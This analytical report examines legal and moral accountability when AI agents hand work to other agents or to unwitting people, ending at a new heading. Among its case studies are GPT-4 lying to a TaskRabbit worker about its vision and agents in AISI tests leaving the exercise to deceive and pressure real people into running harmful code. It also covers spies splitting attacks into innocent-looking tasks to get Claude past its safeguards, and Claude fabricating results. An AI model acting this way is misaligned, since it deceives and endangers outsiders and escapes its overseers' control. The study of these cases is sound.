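# Accountability when AI agents delegate to other agents or to unwitting people

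## How AI agents pass work on, and who stands in the chain

An AI agent is software, built on an AI model, that plans and acts towards a goal with little supervision. In an example from *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026), a chatbot can name the best train from Paris to London, while an AI agent will also book the ticket. AI agents have begun to pass some of their work to other AI agents, to software tools and to people they hire online. Some of those people do not know what the work is for, or that an AI agent assigned it.

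When work passed on by AI agents harms someone, several people and firms may have contributed, possibly without any of them intending or foreseeing the harm. Lawyers, philosophers and engineers disagree about who should be held accountable. One proposal borrows innocent agency, an old rule of criminal law under which the offender is whoever uses an unknowing person to carry out the act. Another would make businesses answer for AI agents as employers answer for staff under the rule of respondeat superior. Others would make someone pay compensation without proof of fault, place legal duties on the AI system itself, or build limits and records into every transfer of work. Each proposal depends on assumptions about how work is passed on and what the participants know at the time.

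### From one instruction to many acts

A delegation chain is the series of hand-offs from the person who set a goal to whoever performs the final act. *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), distinguishes delegation from dividing a job into pieces because whoever delegates also transfers authority and responsibility, which raises the question of who is accountable for the outcome. A person can delegate to an AI agent, and an AI agent can delegate to another AI agent or to a person, and one chain may contain all three kinds of hand-off.

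Delegation starts when a user states a goal in ordinary language. The statement is nearly always incomplete because, as *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) points out, it is impractical to write down every situation that might arise. An AI agent called the orchestrator then splits the task and assigns the parts to subagents. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, described this step in its own research system in a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. The lead agent gives each subagent an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and boundaries for the task. Early versions of the system sometimes started 50 subagents for a simple query.

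A subagent is an AI agent that receives part of a task from another AI agent, called the parent. According to Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*, a guide for programmers, a subagent ordinarily begins a fresh conversation with its own standing instructions, any general instructions for the project, and the prompt that the parent wrote for it. It does not receive the user's conversation with the parent or the results the parent has already collected, although programmers can also use a variant that copies the whole conversation. The parent receives only the subagent's final message, and may shorten it before the user reads it. This design is useful because a subagent can search dozens of files without filling the parent's working memory with them.

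The separation is wider when the subagent belongs to another company. Google released a standard for such hand-offs, called Agent2Agent, or A2A, in April 2025. Ghumare (2026) describes the steps in *A2A v1.0*. The receiving agent publishes a "card" that lists its skills and address. The calling agent reads the card, sends a message, typically gets back a task number, follows the task through states such as "working" or "input required", and collects the result. The calling agent gets no access to the other agent's tools, memory, model or plan. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026), more than 150 organisations back the standard, and companies in finance and supply chains already use it to delegate "without a human brokering the handoff".

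Some parts of a job need a person, such as checking that a shop exists at its address. For these, an AI agent can hire a tasker, a person who does a task that an AI agent has set. It usually does so through the programming interface of an online labour platform, which lets software operate the service directly. Krook notes that the user must first have supplied card details or a login, so a human at some point gave the AI agent the means to spend money.

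The people and firms around a chain each see a piece of it:

| Party | Part in the chain | What it normally sees |
|---|---|---|
| User | Gives the AI agent its goal | The goal and the final answer, seldom the steps between |
| Deployer | Puts the AI agent into service | The permissions and logs of its own AI agent, but not the workings of another company's |
| Developer | Builds the model or the AI agent | How the system behaves in tests; particular jobs only if it also runs the service and examines the logs |
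| Platform | Lists the task and passes on the payment | The wording of the task and the account that posted it, but not the goal behind it |
| Tasker | Performs the act | The task description and the pay |

One firm can fill several of these roles. The developer plays a part even in jobs it never sees, because its built-in instructions and safeguards operate whatever the user types. The platform may not know whom it is dealing with. On RentAHuman, a marketplace where AI agents hire people, an AI agent can register its own account or link to a human operator. Taskers there cannot reliably tell whether a person or an AI agent posted a task, according to Mehta and Deshkumar's *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026).

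### What a hand-off can weaken

When work is passed on, knowledge of its purpose is the easiest thing to lose. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), a commentary by an Iranian attorney, describes a hypothetical user who gives an AI agent a single instruction to learn another person's daily movements. The AI agent divides the job into small errands for different workers, each of whom observes one ordinary fact. Only the AI agent and the user have the whole picture. This takes no special cunning, since any capable assistant divides goals into errands.

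Tomašev and his co-authors borrow the term "zone of indifference" from the study of organisations, where it means the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without scrutiny. Safety training and standing instructions set this range for current AI agents, which carry out a request if it breaks no firm rule. In a long chain, a small misreading of what the user wanted can therefore pass from one agent to the next with nothing to stop it.

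Control over the act means being able to steer or stop it. A user keeps some control by limiting what the AI agent may spend or by requiring approval before certain steps. Under A2A, a calling agent can try to cancel a task that is still running, but not one that has finished. The option to cancel is decent protection for a research job that takes a day, but almost useless for a two-minute phone call.

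Accountability also depends on a record of who asked for what, and in which words. The A2A standard gives a task a number and a history but does not cover what the receiving agent does inside its own company's systems. Every company in a chain could therefore keep careful logs without anyone having a record of the whole chain. *AUDITA* (2026), a proposal for auditing systems of many AI agents, treats this as a separate problem because blaming someone and explaining a harm to the public both require evidence of conduct. Knowledge, control and the record can fail separately. For example, a tasker may understand the purpose of a task but leave no record of that understanding, and a fully logged chain may run too fast for anyone to interrupt.

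Most delegation is routine and harms nobody. A subagent can check a date without being told why it matters. Sometimes an omission does matter, as when the orchestrator writes a short prompt that accidentally leaves out a limit the user had in mind, and the subagent proceeds without it. An AI agent can also delegate to avoid a check, getting someone else to perform an act after it meets a barrier such as a refusal or a rule that only a person may proceed. All of these can look identical to the recipient, even in the wording of the task. They differ in why the work was handed off, and often the only evidence of that is in the orchestrator's logs.

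### The law involved

Details vary between countries, but the law generally distinguishes crimes, which the state prosecutes and punishes, from civil wrongs, for which the injured person or firm can sue, usually for money. One event can be both. For most crimes, a prosecutor must prove a forbidden act and mens rea, a guilty state of mind such as intention, knowledge or recklessness. In a civil claim for negligence, as Gabison and Xian explain, the court asks whether the defendant took reasonable care, which depends largely on what the defendant should have foreseen. Someone who meant no harm may therefore escape conviction and still owe compensation.

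Only a legal person, meaning an entity that can hold rights and duties, can stand trial or defend a lawsuit. Human beings and companies are legal persons. AI agents are not, and according to Krook, the law treats them as software or property. When an AI agent hires a tasker, someone else must therefore be the party to the contract. JURIST lists the candidates as the developer, the platform and the company that owns the account.

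The word "agent" can be confusing because it also has a legal meaning. A legal agent is a person or firm with authority to act for another, called the principal, as an estate agent acts for a landlord. Krook thinks the word suits AI agents because they may do much the same work. But Gabison and Xian point out that a legal agency relationship needs the agreement of both sides, which current AI systems cannot give.

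### The warehouse example

In an invented case, a firm asks its AI agent whether a rival's warehouse has opened. The agent, acting as orchestrator, passes the job to another company's subagent. The subagent pays a tasker $25 to phone the warehouse with a script that falsely says the call is on behalf of the fire inspectorate. The tasker believes the script and makes the call. The warehouse shuts for a day, and the rival loses $90,000.

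The firm is the user, and it is also the orchestrator's deployer if it runs the orchestrator itself. The other company is the subagent's deployer. Each AI agent also has a developer, perhaps the same one for both.

The original question was sound, and the falsehood entered two hand-offs later, in a script that the firm might never have seen. If the two AI agents used a standard like A2A, the orchestrator would have received progress reports and a result but would not have seen how the subagent got it. The tasker saw the script but not the original question. The call was over by the time an answer came back, and its wording would survive only in the other company's logs or in the tasker's messages. The lie may have been a way around a check, since a warehouse may well tell an inspector what it would not tell a competitor, but the facts do not show why the script was written that way.

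This may be a case of what Matthias called a responsibility gap, where nobody has enough control over a machine's action to take responsibility for it. His 2004 paper, *The responsibility gap*, argued that we can justly hold people responsible only for what they control, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose freely among alternatives. With an ordinary machine, the manufacturer answers for defects, and the operator, who has a manual and can predict what the machine will do, answers for its use. Matthias then imagined a lift that learns from traffic in its building and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss a business meeting at great cost. The lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory, so the manufacturer could not have predicted or prevented the delay. Matthias thought society would have to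 face such gaps because giving up the machines was not realistic.

His examples only partly fit today's AI agents. The lift keeps learning while it runs, but most AI agents run on a model whose training ended before release. His point about software that moves about and acts on its own applies better. Such software works outside its creator's "observation horizon", and the creator may learn of a fault only much later. The warehouse call is outside that horizon for the firm and both developers.

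According to *The Accountability Horizon* (2026), a theoretical paper on groups of people and AI agents, the philosophers Santoni de Sio and Mecacci later divided the problem into four gaps. *AUDITA* lists these as culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. The distinction is useful because one gap can occur without the others. For example, a court might find someone to blame for the warehouse closure while the rival never gets a proper explanation of it.

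An older difficulty, the problem of many hands, can arise without AI. The political theorist Dennis Thompson described it in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), arguing that so many officials contribute to a government decision, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any of them responsible. Unlike a responsibility gap, where nobody qualifies for blame, this problem may involve several people who are each partly to blame, and the difficulty is identifying them and deciding how much blame each deserves.

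Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, is more hopeful than Matthias about holding individuals to blame. He asks whether a person's act or omission helped cause the outcome, and whether the person acted in ignorance or under compulsion. He rejects the excuse that someone else would have done it anyway, because if it cleared one person it would clear everyone in turn. A tasker whom the subagent could have replaced in minutes might be tempted to use that excuse. Ignorance excuses people only if it was neither deliberate nor negligent, and an executive can be to blame for a subordinate's mistake without having foreseen that particular mistake, if mistakes of that kind were probable. By this standard, a firm that never imagined a call about fire safety would still have to show that it had no reason to expect its AI agent, or one further down the chain, to obtain information by deceit.

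Thompson also concedes that even after everyone has received a fair share of blame, the shares may add up to less than the harm. A vague question, a short prompt and a $25 phone call are small faults, if they are faults at all, compared with a $90,000 harm.

No human in the warehouse case ordered a lie, so it is unclear whose intention a criminal court should examine, and whether it matters that someone wanted the answer badly enough to delegate the question. The rival could be left to bear the loss, or a court could shift it to the firm, the other company, a developer or the tasker, in shares that would depend on whether the surviving records let the court reconstruct who did what. The tasker believed the script, but it is unclear whether a careful person would have believed it too, or would have asked why a fire inspectorate was paying a stranger $25 to make its calls.

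## Documented cases of AI agents using people and other agents

Each of the best-documented cases resembles part of the warehouse example. An AI model has lied to a tasker about who was asking for help. Software has offered strangers money to telephone a public library and report what they heard. AI agents have tried to persuade outsiders to do things while hiding the purpose, and a group of spies has used a similar deception on an AI model. Most of these cases caused little known harm, so they show more about how delegation chains form than about how a court would treat one.

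### The TaskRabbit test

Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it gave the Alignment Research Center early access to versions of the model. The center's evaluators wanted to know whether GPT-4 could copy itself to other computers and acquire resources without help. They connected it to a simple program that let it run code, reason in writing and delegate to copies of itself.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, a document on the model's risks, describes the model getting a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated visitors. The model messages a worker on TaskRabbit, an online platform for odd jobs, to ask for help. The worker asks whether it is a robot. The model reasons that it should not reveal that it is one and replies that it has a vision impairment. The worker then provides the answer.

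That version leaves out most of what the researchers did. ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example* includes a redacted log of the episode. In the opening prompt, the evaluators told the model that it could not solve CAPTCHAs, that it wanted an account with a paid service that solves them, and that its task was to hire a human to create the account. They also gave it a TaskRabbit login, a false name and a debit card with $250 on it. They had not yet built a way for the model to use a web browser, so a researcher typed and clicked on its behalf and sent back a text description of each page. The researcher was "fairly forgiving" when a command was ambiguous.

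The model wrote the job description and offered $20. The tasker created the account in about 15 minutes. When the model tried to log in, it encountered another CAPTCHA and proposed delegating the problem to another copy of itself. The researcher replaced that step with one written by hand, in which they noted that the tasker knew how to solve CAPTCHAs. The model then went back to the tasker, sent a screenshot and got an answer, but a second puzzle followed. The tasker then asked, with a laughing emoji, whether the customer was a robot.

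The model came up with the lie about poor eyesight on its own. It also gave the tasker five stars and a 10% tip. The second puzzle had expired by the time the model returned to the login page, and the researcher ended the test to avoid pressing the tasker further.

The episode shows that a 2023 model would deceive a hired person, without instructions to lie, when the truth might have interfered with the task. The prompt supplied the idea of hiring someone, and the researcher supplied the idea of asking the same person to solve the next puzzle, so the episode does not show that the model would think of either itself. OpenAI describes the examples in its card as "cherry picked", and the evaluators found these versions of GPT-4 ineffective at replicating on their own. In later work, ARC Evals no longer helped models that got stuck, and intervened only to get past refusals.

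The test is long out of date as a measure of what AI agents can do, but it is still relevant to accountability. The tasker understood the act but not who was asking for it, and got a false answer to a direct question. If the job had done harm, the people behind it would have been easy to find, because the evaluators set the goal, supplied the money and watched each step.

### A marketplace built for AI agents

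RentAHuman, a marketplace launched in February 2026, lets AI agents hire people without a researcher at the keyboard. An agent can search the site's workers by skill, location and hourly rate, book one, and follow the job to completion without opening a web page. It connects through either an ordinary programming interface or the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of giving AI models access to outside tools. The platform holds the payment in escrow and releases it when the worker finishes. Within two weeks of launching, the platform reported 4.8 million site visits and 539,000 registered workers in more than 100 countries.

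There was far less work than those numbers suggest. Mehta and Deshkumar downloaded every listing publicly visible on 20 February and found 303. A single listing can offer hundreds of places, so together they offered 12,049. Two listings were jokes priced at about $1 million. The rest paid between $1 and $1,000 per worker, with a median of $25.

Of the 303 listings, 99 (32.7%) came through programmatic channels: 47 through MCP and 52 through the programming interface. The other 204 came through the website. Mehta and Deshkumar could tell the channels apart because the platform gives each account an identifier that depends on how it logs in.

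The identifier shows how a listing was posted but not who decided to post it. A person can post jobs using an access key and a short script that involves no AI model, or can tell an AI assistant what to post and approve the wording before it goes out. An AI agent can also operate the website as a person would, and its listings would then be among the 204. Mehta and Deshkumar therefore call 32.7% a lower bound on programmatic activity. It is not a lower bound on posting by autonomous AI agents, which could have posted only a few of the listings or more than 99.

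The researchers found other signs of automation. One account posted 20 listings under three names, including "Claude", with a median gap of 28 seconds between posts. Other accounts reused near-identical templates. Some listings told workers to send their results to an address that works only on the poster's own computer, a mistake that a person would be unlikely to make. These signs make it improbable that people typed the posts by hand, but an ordinary script could leave the same traces.

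Seven listings from an account named "Cursor Agent" are the most likely cases of an AI agent acting on its own initiative. The account handed out pieces of software and design work, apparently from inside a program for writing code and possibly without the programmer's knowledge. Mehta and Deshkumar say they cannot rule out a human operator even for these listings.

Taskers could not tell from the platform's label for the type of poster whether a job came from an AI agent. The label was "human" on 300 of the 303 listings, including, by Mehta and Deshkumar's count, all 99 programmatic ones. It seems to have been a default setting and was presumably true for many of the website listings, but it would have misled a tasker who checked it before accepting a job from an AI agent.

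### What the listings asked for

Mehta and Deshkumar separately read all the listings, marked those that raised a security concern, and sorted those into six classes of abuse. Their agreement was high, at 0.86 for the marking and 0.81 for the sorting, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

| Class of abuse | Listings | Median pay | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
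| Reconnaissance and verification | 12 | $10 | Phone a public library and confirm its opening hours |
| Account fraud | 8 | $13 | Open email accounts in bulk |
| Social media manipulation | 5 | $1 | Follow an account |
| Referral fraud | 5 | $4 | Join a cryptocurrency exchange through a referral link |
| Posing as someone else | 4 | $60 an hour | Attend job interviews under another person's profile |
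| Help with one-time login codes | 1 | $60 | Give unspecified "assistance" |

The word "abuse" is too strong for some of these. The reconnaissance class includes geotagged photographs of a glacier and a request to meet a man outside a venue in Barcelona at exactly 19:30 with a cold soft drink. It also includes the library calls, the closest real counterpart to the warehouse example. Software posted seven such jobs, asked taskers to note the number they dialled, the time and the opening hours, and apparently collected the answers without anyone reading them first. A company updating an online map and a burglar might post the same request. Mehta and Deshkumar concede that such a task looks harmless whatever its purpose, so their coding cannot show what the purpose was.

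They also describe a hypothetical attack in which taskers phone organisations under a false pretext, believing the job to be routine. It closely resembles the warehouse call, but they did not observe it. In other classes the tasker would have known much more. Someone who attends interviews and daily meetings under another person's name, with instructions to be discreet, can hardly think the employer knows.

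Several of the study's figures do not match:

- **Applications.** The text gives a total of 50,953, but the figures for the three channels add up to 29,953. The difference is exactly 21,000, which looks like a slip.
- **Places filled.** The text has 295 of the 303 listings (97.4%) wholly or partly filled, although 168 were still open and 50 had been cancelled. The same passage also uses 295 as the number of places filled, which would be 2.4% of the 12,049 available. A table in the paper puts the rate at 0.8%. On either of the lower figures, very few applicants got work.
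- **Abusive listings.** The six classes add up to 35, and the coders put two listings in two classes each. Yet the authors report that seven simple screening rules caught 51 cases of abuse, which leaves at least 16 without a class.
- **Pay.** The paper's summary gives $25 as the median price of the abusive tasks. That is the median for all listings, and four of the six abusive classes paid less.

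About 12% or 17% of the listings were suspect, depending on which count is right. Neither figure is unusual for online work. Mehta and Deshkumar cite earlier research that put the share of abusive jobs on Freelancer.com, an ordinary freelance marketplace, at about 30%. The screening rules raised only one false alarm, but Mehta and Deshkumar wrote them after labelling the same listings, so the rules would probably do worse on new ones.

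The study also cannot show how much of the work anyone did. One author applied for a job following an Instagram page, followed the page, sent proof, and was never accepted or paid. Of the 37 listings marked as completed, 35 recorded no places filled. Mehta and Deshkumar suspect that posters often get free work this way, but one trial on a new platform is weak evidence, and some posters may have given up. The study is good evidence that anyone with an access key could advertise dubious errands cheaply and in the open, but it does not trace any errand through to a victim.

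### AI agents as managers

An AI agent that hires people can tell applicants that an AI is hiring. Andon Labs, a start-up that tests how AI agents behave in real businesses, has put agents in charge of a café in Stockholm and a shop in San Francisco. Nextgov's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026) describes how Mona, the AI agent that manages the café, recruited a barista. The first line of the job advertisement disclosed that an AI was hiring. About 30 people applied, some with doctorates. After a voice interview over Zoom, Mona chose someone with four years' experience of making coffee.

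Andon Labs signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco and left its design to an AI agent called Luna, according to blooloop's *Andon Market*. Fortune (2026) reports that Luna hired two full-time workers, while Pirate Wires, which interviewed a part-time employee, counts three hires. Andon Labs is the staff's legal employer and guarantees their pay, so it is clear who is accountable for the AI manager, but only because the company volunteered for the role.

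It is harder to establish who makes a particular decision. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that Luna dismissed a worker who had arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written the attendance policy but did not apply it until someone told Luna to look it up. "The AI fired him" and "the company fired him through the AI" are both fair descriptions. *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name on the website of the shop, Andon Market, describes dozens of decisions a day, most made without human input. But an AI agent's description of its own independence is weak evidence, and the dismissal shows how much a single human prompt can matter.

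The managers have also made expensive mistakes. The Stockholm café lost 93.8% of its starting 300,000 kronor (about $28,000) in under three months. Willison (2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of an order for 120 eggs, although the café had no stove. Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, and the staff pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. The baristas could correct Mona because they knew the kitchen and had an ongoing job in which they could object, while a tasker hired for one $25 errand has neither advantage.

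These experiments are small, and much of the information in the press coverage comes from Andon Labs. They show that an AI agent can recruit and supervise people openly, with a legal employer in place. They are weak evidence of what happens when whoever runs the agent wants to stay hidden.

### Outsiders drawn into a security test

Luna and Mona hired people because running a business required it. In July 2026, agents being tested by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, approached outsiders although nobody had asked them to. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a comparison of two simulated computer networks on which an agent has to solve a security puzzle, such as finding a protected piece of data. The institute ran seven models for a total of 122 attempts. In 10 of them, agents left the exercise and acted against real people and organisations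 on the live internet. The institute counted 19 such acts, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two, in a single run, by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

In the most serious sequence of events, an AI agent proposed a harmful change to an open-source project, whose code anyone can read and suggest improvements to. It then invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept the change, but the maintainer refused. The agent also sent messages and files to other people, trying to get them or their AI coding tools to run harmful code. One member of the public became suspicious and examined the code in a secure, isolated environment.

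If the maintainer had given in, they would have performed the decisive act without knowing its purpose or who was behind the request. They would have been in much the same position as the warehouse tasker, but unpaid.

Another part of the incident is harder to describe as delegation. One AI agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others working on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing accounts it had set up. AI agents in later runs found and used this material, though no orchestrator had assigned them a part of the task and the institute had not set the runs up to work together. An investigator who read only the log of a later run might see an AI agent using an account and not know why the account existed.

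AISI's own choices contributed to this behaviour. It had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse and given the AI agents internet access so they could download tools. It had not told them to avoid deceiving people, because this had not seemed necessary for models with safety training. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agents to treat the puzzle as impossible to solve within the rules. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push models towards breaking limits, but says some agents behaved this way even when they had what they needed to solve the puzzle properly.

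If each run used one model, 9 of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (about one in five) included unsanctioned acts. That rate should not be applied to ordinary use, because the filters were off, some of the tasks were faulty, and the runs were not independent, since later agents built on what earlier ones had left. Most of the acts belonged to a single sustained effort. The institute also does not know to what extent the agents treated the people they contacted as real or as characters in a fictional exercise.

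The acts began on 25 July, and the institute's general security monitoring noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July. Staff shut everything down within about an hour. The institute wrote in its technical report that, "to the best of our knowledge", the acts caused no real-world harm (quoted in Willison, 2026). It acknowledges some limited effects, and the maintainer had to deal with fictitious people. The institute also admits that in several cases only human vigilance stopped the acts from succeeding. This account comes from the institute, which ran the tests, but it is detailed and unflattering to the institute, which makes it more credible.

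### An AI model as the unwitting party

People can also hide the purpose of work from an AI model. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation, detected by the company in mid-September 2025, in which spies used its Claude models against about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a "handful" of successful intrusions and attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of cyberattacks and their methods, reports only a "likely China nexus".

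The human operators chose the targets. Their software used Claude as an orchestrator that divided each attack into technical tasks for Claude subagents. Each task looked legitimate in isolation, and the operators lied about who they were and what the work was for. JURIST's commentary imagined an AI agent using people in much the same way, by dividing surveillance into innocent-looking errands for them.

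Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. It bases this on the speed, volume and pattern of requests but doesn't set out a calculation. In one sequence it describes, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a human then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the next step. The percentage describes effort and is a bad measure of responsibility, because the people who did the remaining 10 to 20% picked the victims, approved the move from reconnaissance to breaking in, and decided which data to take.

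Claude was only partly "unwitting". The subagents had plenty of information about the acts, which included testing stolen passwords and sorting data by its value to an intelligence service, but not about their true purpose or the fact that the systems' owners had not given permission. Permission matters because much of the same work is lawful when a company has hired someone to test its defences. A human tester would normally want proof of that before starting. The operators' story was enough to get Claude to start, and Anthropic detected the campaign only because the activity went on for so long.

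Anthropic could see a pattern that no single subagent could, because it runs the service and can compare activity across accounts. Over ten days it banned accounts, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. The operators did not fully control their AI agents. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by reporting passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its results.

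The operators at the top of this chain intended the intrusions, so no responsibility gap arises there. It is less clear how much Anthropic should have done to prevent them. The main evidence is the company's own report, which does not name the victims and covers only the use of Claude.

The five cases differ in who lacked information, and only the espionage campaign is known to have done serious harm to outsiders.

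| Case | Who set the goal | Who was unwitting | Did harm follow? | How strong is the evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaskRabbit test, 2023 | The evaluators | The tasker, about who was asking | None known | Strong on the lie, because the evaluators published the log; weak on autonomy, because a researcher helped |
| RentAHuman listings, 2026 | Mostly unknown | Taskers, about the poster and often the purpose | Unknown | Good on what posters offered, despite conflicting totals; weak on who they were and what followed |
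| Andon Labs' café and shop, 2026 | Andon Labs | Not the Stockholm applicants, whom the advertisement informed | Business losses and one dismissal | Moderate, from press visits and the company's accounts |
| AISI security tests, 2026 | The institute | The maintainer and others whom the AI agents approached | No serious harm found | Strong on the events; weak on how often they would happen elsewhere |
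| Espionage campaign, 2025 | The human operators | Claude, about the purpose and the lack of permission | Yes, a handful of intrusions | Moderate, mainly from one company's report |

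## The view that whoever uses an unknowing intermediary is the offender

The people behind the 2025 espionage campaign seem like the obvious offenders, even though Claude did most of the technical work. Criminal law has long treated people who act through an unknowing human in much the same way. The innocent-agent doctrine, in which "agent" means a human being rather than software, applies when a person who has the mens rea for a crime causes someone who lacks it to perform the act. A court can then convict the first person as the perpetrator, and the second is not guilty.

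Applying the doctrine to AI agents requires no new law or theory of machine minds. A prosecutor looks for a person with the guilty mind and asks whether that person caused the act. The result also matches ordinary ideas of blame. Krook quotes a textbook by the criminal lawyer Glanville Williams that compares the person who performs the act to a puppet. Without such a rule, anyone could avoid conviction by hiring an unknowing stranger, which AI agents have made cheap to do.

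### Poison, false accounts and a rape case

The best-known early case dates from the 1570s. John Saunders wanted to kill his wife and marry someone else. He gave her a roasted apple containing arsenic, which his adviser Alexander Archer had bought for the purpose. She ate a little and gave the rest to their daughter Eleanor, who was about three. *The Poisoned Apple of Malice* (Crofts, 2013) reprints a report from the time, in which Saunders tells his wife that apples are bad for small children but lets Eleanor eat it because he fears arousing suspicion. The court convicted him of murdering Eleanor even though he had meant to kill his wife. His wife, who had handed over the apple, was not guilty because she did not know about the poison.

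Saunders was in the room and could have stopped it. In two later cases, the poison passed through two innocent people. *The Doctrine of Innocent Agency* (Alldridge, 1990) describes a woman in 1665 who gave one daughter a powder for her estranged husband's cold. Another daughter gave it to him, and he died. The court convicted the woman of murder and found no fault in either daughter. In *R v Michael* (1840), a mother gave her baby's nurse laudanum, a preparation of opium, and called it medicine. The nurse thought the baby didn't need any and put it away, but her young son later gave the baby a fatal dose. The mother was guilty of murder, although she hadn't planned for the boy to give it.

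Other cases involve deception and are closer to office work. In *R v Butt* (1884), an employee gave false information to his employer's bookkeeper, who entered it in good faith. The court convicted the employee of falsifying the accounts as the principal offender. In the 1970s John Stonehouse, a British politician, staged his own disappearance so that his wife, who knew nothing of the plan, would claim on his life insurance. The authorities found him before she claimed, and the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, upheld his conviction for attempting to obtain property by deception. Someone who sets up an unknowing intermediary can therefore commit a crime even if the intermediary never acts.

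The most important modern case is *R v Cogan and Leak* (1975). Leak persuaded a drunken friend, Cogan, to have sex with Leak's wife, who did not consent. Both men stood trial, although Krook writes that prosecutors did not charge Cogan. According to Quimbee's *Regina v. Cogan and Leak*, a summary for law students, Cogan was convicted of rape because his belief that she consented was unreasonable, and Leak was convicted of aiding and abetting him. Both appealed, and ICLR's *Regina v. Cogan* (1975), the heading of the official law report, confirms that the Court of Appeal heard the case. The House of Lords had ruled weeks earlier that an honest belief in consent was a defence even if it was unreasonable, so the Court of Appeal quashed Cogan's conviction. It upheld Leak's. In a passage quoted in *Regina v Cogan and Another*, a digest of the judgment, the judges reasoned that Leak had persuaded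 Cogan "to use his body as the instrument for the necessary physical act".

The judges added that prosecutors could have charged Leak as the principal offender, acting through an innocent agent. They did not need to decide this, because the charge was aiding and abetting. The case is therefore firm authority that an instigator can be guilty when the performer is not, but weaker authority for calling the instigator the perpetrator. The House of Lords later approved of the case. In *R v Howe* (1987), which concerned people who force others to kill, one judge thought *Cogan* would settle the matter if the answer were not already obvious, according to an extract in vLex's *R v Cogan* (1975).

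Alldridge thinks English textbooks exaggerate the doctrine. In the poisoning cases, he argues, the courts needed only the ordinary rule that a murderer is someone who intentionally causes a death, and the innocent people were part of how the death came about. He does not want the instigators to go free, and he disagrees with the doctrine's defenders mainly about which offence to charge and how to describe the instigator's part in it.

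### The doctrine in written codes

Legislators have put versions of the rule into statutes. The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute drafted for US states to adopt or adapt, includes it in section 2.06(2)(a), reproduced in Open Casebook's *Accomplice Liability*. Someone is accountable for another's conduct if, with the kind of culpability the offence requires, they cause "an innocent or irresponsible person" to engage in it. Hawaii's legislature enacted nearly the same words in 1972. US federal law has a broader provision, section 2(b) of title 18 of the United States Code. German law and the Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court, have their own versions.

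| Provision | Who or what comes between the offender and the act | State of mind required |
|---|---|---|
| Model Penal Code, section 2.06(2)(a) | An innocent or irresponsible person | Whatever the offence requires |
| Maine Criminal Code, section 57(2)(A) | An innocent person, or one who is not criminally responsible | Intention, knowledge, recklessness or criminal negligence, if sufficient for the offence |
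| 18 USC 2(b) | Unspecified; the offender "causes an act to be done" | Wilfulness |
| German Criminal Code, section 25(1) | Another person | Whatever the offence requires |
| Rome Statute, Article 25(3)(a) | Another person, whether or not that person is criminally responsible | Normally intent and knowledge |

Under the Maine Legislature's *Criminal liability for conduct of another; accomplices*, the doctrine can cover more than deliberate schemes. If recklessness is enough for a particular crime, someone who recklessly causes an innocent person to commit the act can be guilty of it. Recklessness about what an intermediary might do would usually not be enough for a crime of deliberate deceit.

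Most of these provisions refer to a person in the middle, and an AI agent is not a legal person, so an orchestrator cannot be the "innocent or irresponsible person" in the Model Penal Code. Someone who uses an orchestrator may still be liable, because section 2.06 also covers crimes that people commit by their own conduct, which can include using a tool. The federal wording avoids the problem. According to the official notes in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Principals* (2011), Congress wanted to cover people who cause an essential part of an offence through "an innocent agent or instrumentality", even if they deliberately avoid performing the act themselves.

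### Combining a tool and an innocent person

The doctrine's logic may apply twice in a delegation chain, first to the AI agent as an instrument and then to the tasker as an innocent agent. The first application is simpler. In a University of Chicago dissertation, Capps imagines a man who programs a drone to take someone's wallet. The man commits theft, although he never touches the wallet. An AI agent chooses more of its own steps than the drone does, but in law it is still "a mere instrument", as Mukherjee and Chang put it in *Operational Agency* (2026).

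None of the cases above combined a machine with an unwitting person. But the courts in 1665 and 1840 had no difficulty with two innocent people in a row, and it would be odd if replacing one of them with software gave the poisoner a defence. Alldridge quotes Williams's rule that people who have done the last thing they intended to do can cause the result even if someone else is its immediate cause, provided nobody else forms a criminal purpose in between. A tasker who believes a false story has no criminal purpose, and the law does not currently recognise one in an AI agent. A chain of ten AI agents and a tasker therefore poses no greater problem of principle than a single intermediary, although it may be much harder to prove what happened.

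An AI agent that decides to lie is more like a human assistant who thinks up a crime than like a drone. The human assistant might be a separate offender, but for now the user cannot blame the AI agent in this way. A law that treated AI systems as capable of guilt could have the awkward effect of giving a new defence to users, who could argue that the AI agent's own criminal purpose broke the causal chain.

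The doctrine also applies only when there is a criminal act to attribute. Krook gives the example of an AI agent that divides preparations for an attack among several taskers, each of whom buys or looks up something innocuous. Krook calls them innocent agents, but none of them has performed a criminal act. At that stage the user might be guilty of an attempt or a preparatory offence, if the law provides for one. The user would be guilty of the attack itself only if someone carried it out.

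### Does a free choice break the chain?

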